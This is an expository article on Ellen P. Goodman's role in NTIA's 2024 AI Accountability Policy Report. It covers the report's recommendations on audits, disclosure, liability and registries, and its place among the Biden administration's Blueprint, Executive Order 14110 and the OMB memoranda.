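# Ellen P. Goodman at NTIA and the Biden administration's AI accountability agenda

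## Goodman's job at NTIA and how the inquiry was run

Ellen P. Goodman is a law professor at Rutgers University who specialises in information policy law, which covers media, telecommunications, privacy and digital platforms. From 2022 until the end of March 2024 she was Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. She was the principal author of NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which recommended ways for the federal government to hold companies accountable for the AI systems they build and use.

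The report was part of a larger Biden administration agenda on AI. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles. A year later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many AI assignments, and in 2024 the Office of Management and Budget set rules for the agencies' own use of AI. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. NTIA examined how outsiders can check what a company claims about its AI system, and what should happen to the company if the claims are unfounded or the risks unacceptable. It used the word "accountability" only for situations where such consequences exist. It used "AI assurance" for audits, assessments, certifications and other practices that give outsiders grounds to trust a system.

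### An agency that can only advise

NTIA is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, but it has no power to regulate AI companies. That power lies mostly with agencies that each cover a sector or a type of harm, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medicines or the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive business practices. In *Ellen P. Goodman on AI Accountability Policy*, a Center for AI Policy podcast released in September 2024, Goodman compared NTIA's role to a policy think tank's. She said that federal bodies that work across sectors tend to lack regulatory power, "for better and for worse".

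NTIA can shape what others do through its advice, although no regulator, company or member of Congress has to follow it. It can ask the public questions, collect the answers on an open record, propose definitions and send recommendations to the regulators and legislators who have the authority to act on them. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA at the time, told an audience in Pittsburgh that the agency thinks about what the law "ought to say" as well as what it says now (Davidson (2023), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). The notice that opened the AI inquiry, in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, cites similar earlier NTIA projects on data privacy and civil rights and on the "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a piece of software. NTIA also speaks for the executive branch in international discussions of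 information policy, which gave it a part in the Group of Seven's code of conduct for AI developers.

### Goodman's background and duties

Goodman came to AI policy from communications law. According to her Rutgers Law School CV, she worked at the Washington law firm Covington & Burling from 1993 to 2009, where she advised communications companies, governments and nonprofits and litigated challenges to communications rules. She joined the Rutgers faculty in 2003 and later co-founded its Institute for Information Policy & Law. By 2018 she was publishing on algorithmic transparency, including an article on city governments written with Robert Brauneis, and in 2021 she co-led a workshop on algorithmic auditing.

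The work closest to her NTIA project is a paper on audits with Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. It circulated in September 2022 as *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* and appeared in a law journal in 2023 as *Algorithmic Auditing*. Goodman and Trehu noted that governments were adopting or considering mandatory audits of algorithmic systems to hold companies and public agencies accountable for harm. They argued that audits would not achieve this while "audit" had no settled meaning and audit standards remained inadequate. One auditor might examine a model's error rates, another the data behind it, and a third the way an employer uses its scores, and each could call the result an audit. "Audit washing" refers to the danger that a weak audit can draw attention away from a harmful system, or even excuse it. Goodman and Trehu therefore examined who should conduct an audit,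 what it should cover, and why and how it should be done.

Goodman took leave from Rutgers around the time the first version came out. Rutgers Law School announced that she would work with NTIA's Office of Policy and Planning, lead the agency's efforts on AI governance and algorithmic justice, and advise on communications platforms. The phrase "algorithmic justice" was in some use by then. Goodman and Trehu credit it to Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who used it in connection with consumer protection law on data.

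In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), a podcast interview she gave about a month after leaving NTIA, Goodman said she had worked there for about 18 months. Her first task was to conceive and carry out the accountability report. She advised other parts of the government on AI and platform regulation while the Supreme Court was hearing *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned the liability of platforms whose algorithms had recommended or spread terrorist content. The NetChoice cases, in which a technology trade group challenged state limits on content moderation, were in their early stages at the time. She noted that none of these was strictly an AI case, though all involved algorithmic processes. Her work also included international consultations on AI and algorithmic governance.

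### Why she brought the project to NTIA

By her own account, Goodman came up with the idea for the inquiry, which grew out of her writing on audits. She had watched the European Union draft its AI Act, Britain develop the concept of AI "assurance" by analogy with financial auditing, and some American states begin to require audits of AI in particular settings. These efforts all depended on things that barely existed: agreed standards, qualified auditors, and access to the systems under review. She wanted to work out what this infrastructure should look like and ask the people affected what they thought of the options.

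The Federal Register notice supports her description of the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act required very large online platforms to be audited by auditors financially independent of the companies. The draft AI Act would have required checks on certain high-risk systems before deployment. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and Colorado required insurers to test their algorithms for unfair discrimination. But the notice also reports that regulators and scholars used "audit" and "assessment" without standard definitions, and that there was too little access, too few qualified personnel and too few benchmarks. Financial auditors work to fairly uniform accounting rules, whereas companies that report on their environmental and social record choose among many standards. NTIA expected AI to resemble environmental and social reporting for some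 time, with the risk that a narrow audit would create a "false sense" of assurance.

The project began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Davidson (2024), in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, said in March 2024 that NTIA had started "over 18 months ago", which places the start around September 2022, when Goodman arrived. The early start shaped the notice. Its laws and examples mostly concern hiring tools, insurance models and social media platforms, and it names ChatGPT in only one question, about how accountability could work once companies build general-purpose models into other products. Goodman compared working in such a fast-moving field to building a plane while flying it.

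### From consultation to publication

NTIA first consulted stakeholders about what to ask. Davidson then announced the formal request for comment at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023 and thanked Goodman, who joined the panel that followed. She said there that the subject was how to give people good grounds for trusting an AI system, both before its release and throughout its use (Hendrix, 2023, *NTIA Launches "AI Accountability Request for Comment"*, Tech Policy Press).

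The request appeared in the Federal Register two days later, with a deadline of 12 June. It contained 34 questions under six headings:

- the objectives of accountability (eight questions)
- existing resources and models (six)
- which actors and stages of a system's life to cover (five)
- records, data and transparency (four)
- barriers (six)
- government policy (five)

Many of the questions were technical, such as how long developers should keep documentation or how to audit a new hiring tool that has no track record. In others, NTIA questioned the premise of the inquiry. It asked whether accountability practices can have meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, whether some mechanisms might hinder the development of trustworthy AI or unduly burden American developers, and what audits cost and who should pay.

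The inquiry drew a large response for so specialised a subject. Shortly after the deadline, NTIA counted roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The accountability report gives the total as more than 1,440 and notes that an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from organisations or people writing on behalf of their institutions. Industry, including trade associations, accounted for about 48% of the second group, nonprofit advocacy for 37%, and academic and other research organisations for 15%. That works out at around 84 industry submissions, 65 from advocates and 26 from researchers. A few elected and other government officials also commented. In her Technology Policy Institute interview, Goodman gave slightly different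 figures, recalling 34 to 36 questions and about 250 comments from entities. The published figures are more reliable because NTIA drew them from the docket, while she was speaking from memory.

Individuals often wrote about things NTIA had hardly asked about. About 47% of them, or nearly 600 people, objected that generative AI systems were training on copyrighted works without the owners' consent and without paying or crediting them. NTIA had raised intellectual property in only one question, chiefly as a possible obstacle to audits, such as when a company invokes trade secrets to keep an auditor out. Other individuals feared malicious uses of AI and weak controls on it, or doubted the credibility of the people building the systems and making the policy. Many worried about jobs.

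NTIA's report is, in its own words, "largely silent" on intellectual property. It refers the subject to the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, which both had inquiries under way. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it meant that the concern individuals raised most often had little effect on the recommendations. The organisations had more influence on the policy discussion than their numbers would suggest. The report's footnotes on areas of agreement among commenters cite mostly companies, trade associations, advocacy groups and researchers, who had answered the technical questions. The percentages describe only the people who chose to write, so they do not measure public opinion.

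NTIA supplemented the written record with meetings and public discussions. After the comment period closed, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers and then issued the executive order, both of which preceded the final report. NTIA took the order into account in the final text, which it published on 27 March 2024 with eight recommendations on guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Davidson presented the report that day at Yale Law School, and Goodman left the agency within the week.

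### What "principal author" means

On the report's title page, NTIA names Goodman as "principal author" and thanks her and its staff for writing it. Together with her own account of conceiving the project and Davidson's public thanks at the launch of the inquiry, this is good evidence that she originated the work and led the writing, but much weaker evidence of what she personally believed about any given recommendation. The report is written in the agency's voice, with phrases such as "NTIA concludes", and Davidson introduced it as "our contribution to this debate". Goodman's name does not appear in the request for comment. NTIA's acting chief counsel, Stephanie Weiner, signed it, and another official, Travis Hall, took questions about it. Goodman later called the process an education in how government works and in "the different equities involved", by which she meant the competing interests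 of different agencies. That suggests some negotiation over the text, though not which passages changed as a result.

Her interviews are the better source for her own opinions. In the one with the Technology Policy Institute, she stressed that she was speaking personally, as an academic, and on some points she went further than the agency had. In its report, NTIA said that both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, should be accountable, and it asked agencies to work out recommendations on liability. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that she personally thought most liability should fall on deployers, who better understand the risks of a particular use, while developers should have to give them standardised information about what a system can do and how it was tested. She also doubted that private standard-setting bodies could settle trade-offs between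 values such as privacy and fairness, although NTIA had recommended investment in international standards work. The gap is clearest on copyright, where NTIA took no position on the merits but Goodman predicted, as her own view, that the law would eventually have to protect works made partly or wholly by AI.

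## What the accountability report proposed and how its parts connect

In the report that Goodman drafted with NTIA's staff, accountability is a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences. Information covers what a developer discloses about an AI system, the records the developer and deployer keep, and how much access outsiders get. Evaluation includes audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Consequences can come from a court that finds a company liable, a regulator that penalises it, or customers who buy elsewhere.

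NTIA called information and evaluation "accountability inputs" because they make consequences possible without imposing them. For example, a regulator that suspects a company of overstating its product's accuracy needs someone to test the product, and the tester needs data and access. NTIA wrote mostly about these inputs and left the design of liability rules largely to courts, agencies and legislatures.

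### Why disclosure is not enough

NTIA gave the example of a policy that gets developers of high-risk systems to disclose details of their training data and their systems' performance limits. A developer could comply fully and still face no consequences for building a bad system. The disclosure has an effect only if a regulator, litigant or buyer can act on it.

Many disclosures are also too uneven to act on. Developers often publish a "model card", a short document on a model's intended uses, training data and test results. NTIA compared several and found that Meta had broken down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a single collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's size, training data or training method, while the BigScience project listed the specific data sources for its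 BLOOMZ model. When a model card has a gap, readers cannot tell whether the developer withheld something or the gap reflects a feature of the system.

NTIA therefore wanted standard formats, possibly including a label like the one on packaged food, and access for researchers who need to examine a system themselves. How much access they need depends on the question. A researcher may need only a system's inputs and outputs to find out whether it has discriminated, while evaluators may need much deeper access to find out what a criminal could do with a stolen copy of an advanced model. Access can also expose trade secrets and personal data, and researchers who breach a company's terms of service risk a lawsuit.

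### The rejected job applicant

Goodman explained the chain to the Center for AI Policy with a hiring example. An employer uses an AI tool to screen applications, and the tool rejects someone in a way that may amount to unlawful discrimination. The law already forbids such discrimination, whether a person or a program does the screening, but the applicant still has to overcome several obstacles to enforce their rights.

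The applicant may not know that the employer used an AI tool. The rejection then looks like any other, and the applicant has no reason to consult a lawyer. New York City tried to address this by requiring employers to tell candidates when they use such tools.

If the applicant does know and suspects discrimination, a lawyer would want to see how the tool scored other candidates and whether similar people from another group did better. The employer and the vendor hold those records. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that a plaintiff may lack the information even to establish a basic case that a court would hear.

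Even with the records, someone competent has to compare outcomes across groups, choose suitable test data and apply the legal standard for employment. If nobody has done this, the employer may be breaking the law without knowing it. A tool that performed fairly on one workforce may not do so on another. NTIA noted that an employer might need to ask whether the people in the vendor's training data resemble its own applicants.

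Finally, someone has to be held responsible for the result. The employer may blame the vendor, and the vendor may say it only supplied software. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies that build or use AI can exploit uncertainty about whether civil rights law covers them. Without a clear rule on responsibility, the applicant could fail to win any compensation even after proving the harm.

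Better records would also help an employer that had done nothing wrong, because it could show a court how it chose and checked the tool. But market pressure does little for the applicant, who is not the vendor's customer. An employer that gets fast, cheap screening has limited reason to change vendors for the sake of applicants it has rejected.

### The eight recommendations

Nearly all of the recommendations in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) come with qualifications.

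| Group | What the federal government should do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Create guidelines for AI audits and auditors | Work with stakeholders "as appropriate" |
| Guidance | Improve standard disclosures about AI systems | Disclosure to the public only "in some cases"; legislation would help but is not necessary |
| Guidance | Recommend how existing liability rules should apply to AI | Supplement the rules "as needed" |
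| Support | Invest in test data, computing power, access tools, staff and international standards | Access subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security |
| Support | Fund research on testing, access tools and ways to trace the origin of content | Use existing and new capacity |
| Regulatory requirements | Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems | "As needed" and "in some circumstances" |
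| Regulatory requirements | Strengthen the government's capacity to deal with AI across sectors | Tasks "could include" registries; the work could sit in existing or new bodies |
| Regulatory requirements | Require suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance and assurance | Use federally recognised standards "as applicable" |

NTIA told policymakers that they could consider each recommendation independently, since each would contribute something. That was practical advice from an agency that could not enact any of them, but it is in tension with the idea of a chain. Congress or the agencies could adopt only the easiest items, such as standard disclosure formats. The rejected applicant would then face a better-documented tool but have no easier route to a remedy.

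### Mandatory independent evaluation

Only the recommendation on independent evaluation would directly require private companies without federal contracts or grants to let outsiders judge their systems. NTIA proposed this requirement for systems that agencies determine pose a high risk to rights or safety, taking account of where and how people use them. Some agencies could require evaluations under their existing powers, while others would need new powers. Certain systems would need evaluation both before release and at intervals afterwards.

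In the body of the report, NTIA considered audits "probably appropriate" for any high-risk application or model, but recommended requiring them only "regulatory authority permitting". It was even more cautious about licensing, under which a developer would need approval before release. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences for the most capable models. Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, warned that licences would protect the large companies that already dominate the field. NTIA thought it impractical to certify all AI systems and wanted policymakers to weigh the benefits of requiring proof before release against the need to keep the market open to newcomers.

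#### What an evaluator would check

The simplest kind of evaluation tests whether a system performs as the company advertises, within the limits the company has stated. This often allows a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. Another kind measures the system against outside criteria, such as accuracy or the absence of unlawful discrimination, whatever the company has claimed. The difference matters for the job applicant because a vendor that advertises only its tool's speed could pass the first kind of evaluation even if the tool discriminates.

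NTIA's list of what an audit should cover goes well beyond a company's claims. An auditor would ask whether the company had reduced risks to an acceptable level, whether its data were relevant and of good quality, and whether the system had been reviewed by someone with real authority who had not helped build or run it. The auditor would also look at the company's records and what it had told the people affected.

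NTIA wanted companies to assess themselves as well. Internal teams have better access and, for now, more mature methods, but they may also be more forgiving. Several industry groups argued that a company forced to publish its internal findings would search less thoroughly for problems. If those groups are right, that is a reason to keep candid internal reviews private and have a separate outside evaluation.

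#### Standards and value judgements

An auditor needs a threshold to decide whether a risk is "acceptable," and technical standards often lack one. NTIA explained that a standard may describe how to measure a risk without specifying how much is too much. Complying with such a standard does not show that a system is safe enough, so law or regulation has to set the limit.

Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers were good at producing common vocabularies and measurements, including measures of fairness where a clear legal norm against discrimination exists. But she doubted that they could settle trade-offs between values. Bias testing can force a trade-off between privacy and fairness, because an auditor may need sensitive personal data about applicants to find out whether a tool treats groups differently.

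Goodman noted that companies often dominate standards bodies and suggested government grants for advocacy groups that cannot afford to attend regularly. NTIA calculated that it would cost more than $1,700 just to obtain the standards that commenters had cited. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard, a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

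#### Who would do the audits

Some auditors already exist, and Goodman mentioned the large accounting firms and ORCAA, the consultancy associated with the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. They write their own criteria because there are no agreed standards. Goodman thought a narrow audit with clearly defined criteria was reasonable, but that it was unrealistic to expect a single auditor to certify everything from energy use to human rights. She also said there was a degree of "fox guarding the henhouse" when an auditor checks only whether a company has managed its risks to the level the company chose for itself.

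Strict rules on auditor independence would exclude many people from an already small pool of qualified evaluators, while loose rules could produce worthless audits. An auditor who depends on a client's fees may also go easy on that client. NTIA proposed paying for training and research, encouraging certification of auditors, and building enough expertise inside government to step in when private audits fall short.

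Commenters disagreed about the cost of audits. The US Chamber of Commerce put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group called the expense modest compared with what companies spend on developing AI. NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable. Auditors could save money, for example, by building on a company's internal assessments or by using tools that let them run specific queries on a dataset without receiving all of it. NTIA did not estimate the savings.

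### Government capacity across sectors

Requiring evaluations of high-risk systems would be of little use if regulators could not understand the results. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that existing sector regulators were a good foundation but lacked resources, particularly technical staff and computing power. They would still do most of the enforcement, drawing on shared expertise when a case involved AI.

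NTIA similarly recommended baseline requirements for all sectors, with further rules for particular uses. It left open whether an existing agency or a new body should do the central work, and commenters disagreed. Google DeepMind preferred sector regulators with guidance from a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while Microsoft endorsed a new regulator to license foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

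The most concrete proposal was for government registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. A registry of deployments would let people see which high-risk systems are in use, and possibly what their operators have done to protect rights and safety. Journalists, advocates and job applicants could use it without technical training.

The incident registry would collect reports of failures in AI systems already in use. NTIA cited the Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database and the Aviation Safety Reporting System as precedents. It wanted the AI registry to include incidents that caused no harm, because these can reveal a danger early. Deployers might not report their own failures without an incentive or a legal duty, and vague reporting rules could fill the database with trivial entries. Still, a registry could reveal patterns that no individual would notice. A rejected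 job applicant sees only one result, but complaints about the same tool at ten employers would give a regulator good reason to investigate.

A registry of audits would let outsiders see what an auditor had examined and how. One group of commenters suggested making the audit reports available on request. NTIA warned that any registry would have to avoid showing attackers a system's weaknesses.

### Conditions on federal money

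The government can use its spending to influence companies that no AI regulator covers. NTIA recommended that suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound governance and assurance practices for any AI they use in connection with a federal contract or grant. It hoped companies would carry these practices into the rest of the economy. Goodman later noted that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget was in line with this recommendation.

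The condition could be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as assurance. Microsoft suggested that vendors of critical systems attest that they follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. A group of academics and other experts suggested that an agency hire an independent evaluator when it buys an AI tool. Both could fit NTIA's wording, but only the experts' proposal would have an outsider check the vendor's account. The condition's reach is also limited. It might not cover a contractor's use of an AI tool to hire staff for commercial work unrelated to its federal contract.

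### Liability and Goodman's three models

NTIA asked agencies to develop recommendations on liability. It listed questions for the agencies to consider, including whether a company should pay for any harm its system causes or only when it is at fault, and whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. It left most of the questions unanswered.

Goodman said in the Center for AI Policy interview that her own preference was to put most liability on deployers. Developers often compare their models to electricity, which can light a house or set off explosives, and argue that they cannot answer for every use. Goodman compared the models to chemicals, which also have many uses, yet the law can impose limited duties on their manufacturers. An AI developer's duties would likewise be limited, mainly to access and disclosure, including disclosure about training data.

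She added that developers of closed models keep some control, since they can restrict access or cut off a customer who misuses the system, and that they may have some responsibility to modify the model if they learn of misuse. Developers of open models lose that control after release. When one company both builds and operates a chatbot, she would hold it liable as the deployer.

In the hiring case, the employer would be the main defendant and the vendor would owe the employer information. This division makes sense only if someone enforces the duty to disclose. Otherwise the employer is liable for a risk it cannot check, and a small employer may lack the bargaining power to demand test results from a large vendor. Goodman saw a role here for the states, which could define harms and let individuals or state attorneys general sue.

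Asked which existing system of regulation might suit AI, she suggested three, for different purposes:

- **Bank supervision** could suit the largest proprietary models, which may pose unpredictable risks to a whole system, as banks do. The main feature she had in mind was a closer exchange of information with the government. One commenter had pointed NTIA to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.
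- **Drug approval** was, she thought, probably a poor model for most AI, because few systems warrant a gate before release. She valued its effect on knowledge: drug companies had to find out how their own products worked and then disclose it.
- **Financial audit** shows how private practice can become a public standard. The private sector developed the audits and regulators adopted them, so that investors could compare companies.

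In NTIA's account of financial audit, the state plays a larger role. Congress passed the main laws after the crash of 1929 and the collapse of Enron in the early 2000s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to the report the day it came out. In a statement published by ITIF as *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that the report's focus on regulation would not help the United States become a leading adopter of AI. American businesses should be spending money on developers, integrators and engineers, Omaar said, and the policy would divert it to "more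 auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks as more adaptable and more effective in a fast-changing field.

The objection applies more strongly to the mandate for independent evaluation than to the guidance and support recommendations, under which the government would mostly publish advice or spend money. NTIA's own evidence that standards are slow to develop and auditors are scarce supports Omaar's worry about the mandate.

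NTIA's main reply is that evaluation helps a market grow. Buyers who cannot tell reliable systems from unreliable ones may delay a purchase or choose on price alone, in which case developers gain little from investing in safety. Uncertainty about liability can also hold back adoption. A trade association for information managers told NTIA that insurers had long had AI that could analyse photographs of car crashes, but were afraid to use it in case someone contested the decision. A recognised audit and a clear liability rule might make it easier for such companies to adopt AI.

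NTIA also cited ENERGY STAR, the federal label for energy-efficient products, as evidence that buyers respond to trustworthy information. About 1,700 manufacturers take part. But the program is voluntary, so its success supports certification but does not show that audits should be compulsory. Energy use is also far easier to measure than the trustworthiness of an AI system. Financial audit is a better precedent for a mandate, although it rests on accounting rules that took decades to develop and have no equivalent in AI.

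The reply therefore leaves Omaar's economic claim unanswered. NTIA did not show that mandatory audits would increase adoption by more than their cost would reduce it, or that they would catch enough harmful systems to justify the expense. Omaar's short statement offered no figures either, and Omaar weakened the argument by considering only the businesses that adopt AI. A voluntary framework may work well for an employer choosing a hiring tool, but it gives a rejected applicant no right to learn that the employer used the tool or to see the data needed to challenge it.

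## How the report fit with the Blueprint, Executive Order 14110 and the OMB memoranda

NTIA's report was one of six documents in which the Biden administration set out how people should build, buy and use AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. NIST, a standards institute that, like NTIA, is part of the Commerce Department, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. The White House issued Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*) in 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed it in 2024 with two memoranda, M-24-10 (*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*), on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 (*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*), on how they buy it.

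| Document | Author and date | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Office of Science and Technology Policy, October 2022 | Anyone who builds or uses automated systems that affect people's rights or access to services | None |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | None; voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, 30 October 2023 | Federal agencies, except independent regulators | Binding on agencies |
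| Accountability report | NTIA, 27 March 2024 | Agencies, Congress and others who make AI policy | None; advice |
| M-24-10 | OMB, 28 March 2024 | Federal agencies, including independent regulators | Binding on agencies' own use of AI |
| M-24-18 | OMB, 24 September 2024 | Federal agencies outside the intelligence community | Binding on agencies' purchases of AI |

M-24-18 became public on 3 October, with the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

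Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, appear in one row and not another because the documents rest on different authority. Biden left them out of the order's definition of an agency. OMB could include them because two laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 called for guidance on federal AI and defined agencies more broadly.

### Principles and a voluntary method

The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. They apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. The Office of Science and Technology Policy added detailed practices for each principle, such as testing a system under the conditions in which people will use it.

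Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these ideas to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers and journalists. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the Blueprint at the White House and contributed to M-24-10. The article is therefore a well-informed account of how the documents came about, but hardly a detached judgement of their importance.

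NIST's framework, by contrast, helps an organisation manage whatever risks it considers important, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If a company finds that its hiring tool makes more mistakes about older applicants, the company decides whether that is acceptable. Friedler and Selbst conclude that an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework correctly and take few or no steps. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that a company can work through such an assessment in depth or just "check the boxes".

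NIST had a practical reason not to set a risk tolerance, since a single one would make little sense for both music recommendations and surgery. OMB was writing only for federal agencies, and Biden had directed it to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. It therefore named the effects that agencies had to guard against, in language close to the Blueprint's.

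### What Biden commissioned from NTIA

The executive order set eight priorities, including safety, competition, civil rights, the interests of workers and the government's own use of AI. Biden named the Blueprint and the NIST framework as earlier steps his administration would build on. Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that more than half of the order was about encouraging agencies to adopt AI and recruit people with AI skills, whereas her report focused on risks.

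NTIA opened the inquiry that led to its accountability report in April 2023, more than six months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Biden did not commission the report, but his order affected the final text. In it, NTIA counted the testing work that Biden had assigned to NIST towards its own recommendation on audit guidelines.

The accountability report is easy to connect with Executive Order 14110 because the order commissioned a different NTIA report, on AI models with openly available weights. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer. NTIA published that report in July 2024, about four months after Goodman had left. She told the Center for AI Policy that she had read it the night before their interview.

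By Goodman's account, NTIA's central idea was to assess the "marginal risk" of open models, the risk they add beyond that of closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Releasing an open model's weights adds little risk if a criminal could get the same help from a closed model, but more if the closed model's developer would detect the misuse and cut the criminal off. NTIA proposed using marginal risk to decide whether open models need regulation, and listed what the government would need to measure it. The list overlaps with the accountability report, particularly on red-teaming and evaluation, where she thought the government was "a little bit light".

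### How human review became a requirement

Friedler and Selbst trace several safeguards from the Blueprint to M-24-10, and human review is among the clearest examples. In the Blueprint, the Office of Science and Technology Policy called for "timely human consideration and remedy" when an automated system fails, makes an error or produces a result that someone wants to contest. A year later, Biden instructed OMB to write minimum practices for government AI that would include, where appropriate and among other practices, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. In M-24-10, OMB required both for "rights-impacting" AI and kept the Blueprint's phrase "fallback and escalation system" for the review procedure.

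OMB classed AI as "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It classed AI as "safety-impacting" if it had significant effects on such things as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB required testing and monitoring for both. For rights-impacting AI only, it also required checks for discrimination, notice to people of adverse decisions and an offer of human review.

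Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag an application as fraudulent and then rejects it. Under OMB's rules, the agency generally had to notify the applicant, provide a way to contact it and explain any right of appeal. It also had to make a person available to reconsider the case, and could use an existing appeals process to do so. OMB did not require agencies to let applicants opt out of systems used solely to detect fraud.

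The human review safeguard became narrower when OMB made it binding on agencies. The Blueprint covered any system that could meaningfully affect people, whether a company or the government used it, while M-24-10 covered only agencies' use of AI that was a principal basis for a decision. OMB required human review "where practicable" and a remedy "if appropriate", although an agency that could not offer an appeal had to arrange some other form of human oversight. OMB also stated that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so an applicant who was refused a review would have needed to rely on another law to sue the agency.

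### The deadline of 1 December 2024

OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt the required practices. After that, they had to suspend any rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI that did not comply until they had fixed it. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely benefits and harms, test it in realistic conditions and obtain an independent review. The reviewers could work for the same agency if they had not been directly involved in developing the system, so the review did not have to be as independent as an outside audit.

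An agency that could not feasibly meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year, which OMB would not renew. The agency's Chief AI Officer, a post created under the executive order, could also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

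Officers had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and agencies had to publish a summary where the law allowed. A waiver had no fixed end date, but the agency had to certify every year that it was still valid. The same officers were responsible for promoting AI within their agencies, which may have made it harder for them to refuse a colleague's request.

The 2024 AI inventories show how differently agencies applied the rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses, of which 145 affected rights or safety, and Friedler and Selbst found that almost all had extensions. Where the department had no extension, it wrote detailed evaluations, recording, for example, that a model for predicting veterans' suicide risk was becoming less accurate and that clinicians might rely on it too heavily.

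The Department of Justice reported 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. But it entered "None" under key risks for every system in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with well-known problems of false alerts. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses in all, far more than OMB's single technical office could examine, so the safeguards depended heavily on how seriously each agency took them.

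### Procurement as policy

An agency that buys an AI system depends on the vendor for much of the information M-24-10 required. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, describes the Biden administration's approach to such purchases as "procurement as policy". The theory is that if the government demands risk assessments, transparency and testing from its vendors, these practices will become standard throughout the market. A vendor that has tested its product on different demographic groups for a federal customer can offer the results to a bank or hospital at little extra cost. Those buyers may then ask the vendor's competitors for the same.

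M-24-10 contained mostly advice on procurement. In M-24-18, OMB set firmer terms for contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI:

- Vendors had to supply the information an agency needed to monitor the system, which could include its accuracy for different groups and the origin of its training data.
- Agencies had to run their independent evaluations on data they had chosen themselves, and keep it from the vendor where practicable.
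- A contract could not prohibit an agency from disclosing how it tested a system or what it found.
- Vendors had to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, wherever the agency could practicably include such a term.
- For rights-impacting AI, vendors had to give agencies the information they needed to notify people and hear appeals.

The freedom to disclose test results is especially important to the theory, because other buyers can learn from a federal test only if they can see the results. The terms on notice and appeals extended human review to systems that agencies had bought, including those whose workings only the vendor understood.

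#### Alignment with NTIA's recommendation

NTIA's recommendation on contractors and grantees rested on the same theory. NTIA published it one day before OMB issued M-24-10, but NTIA was probably not the source of OMB's rules. OMB (2023) had released a public draft of M-24-10 two days after Biden signed the order, almost five months before NTIA published its report. The draft already contained minimum practices for AI that affects rights and safety.

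Goodman spoke only of alignment, and she told the Technology Policy Institute that she could not "claim direct causation" for the report's impact. She was talking about Congress, where bills with similar ideas were circulating, but the same caution applies to OMB. NTIA and OMB staff may have exchanged ideas before either document appeared, since Goodman's job included consulting other agencies, but the published texts don't show whether they did.

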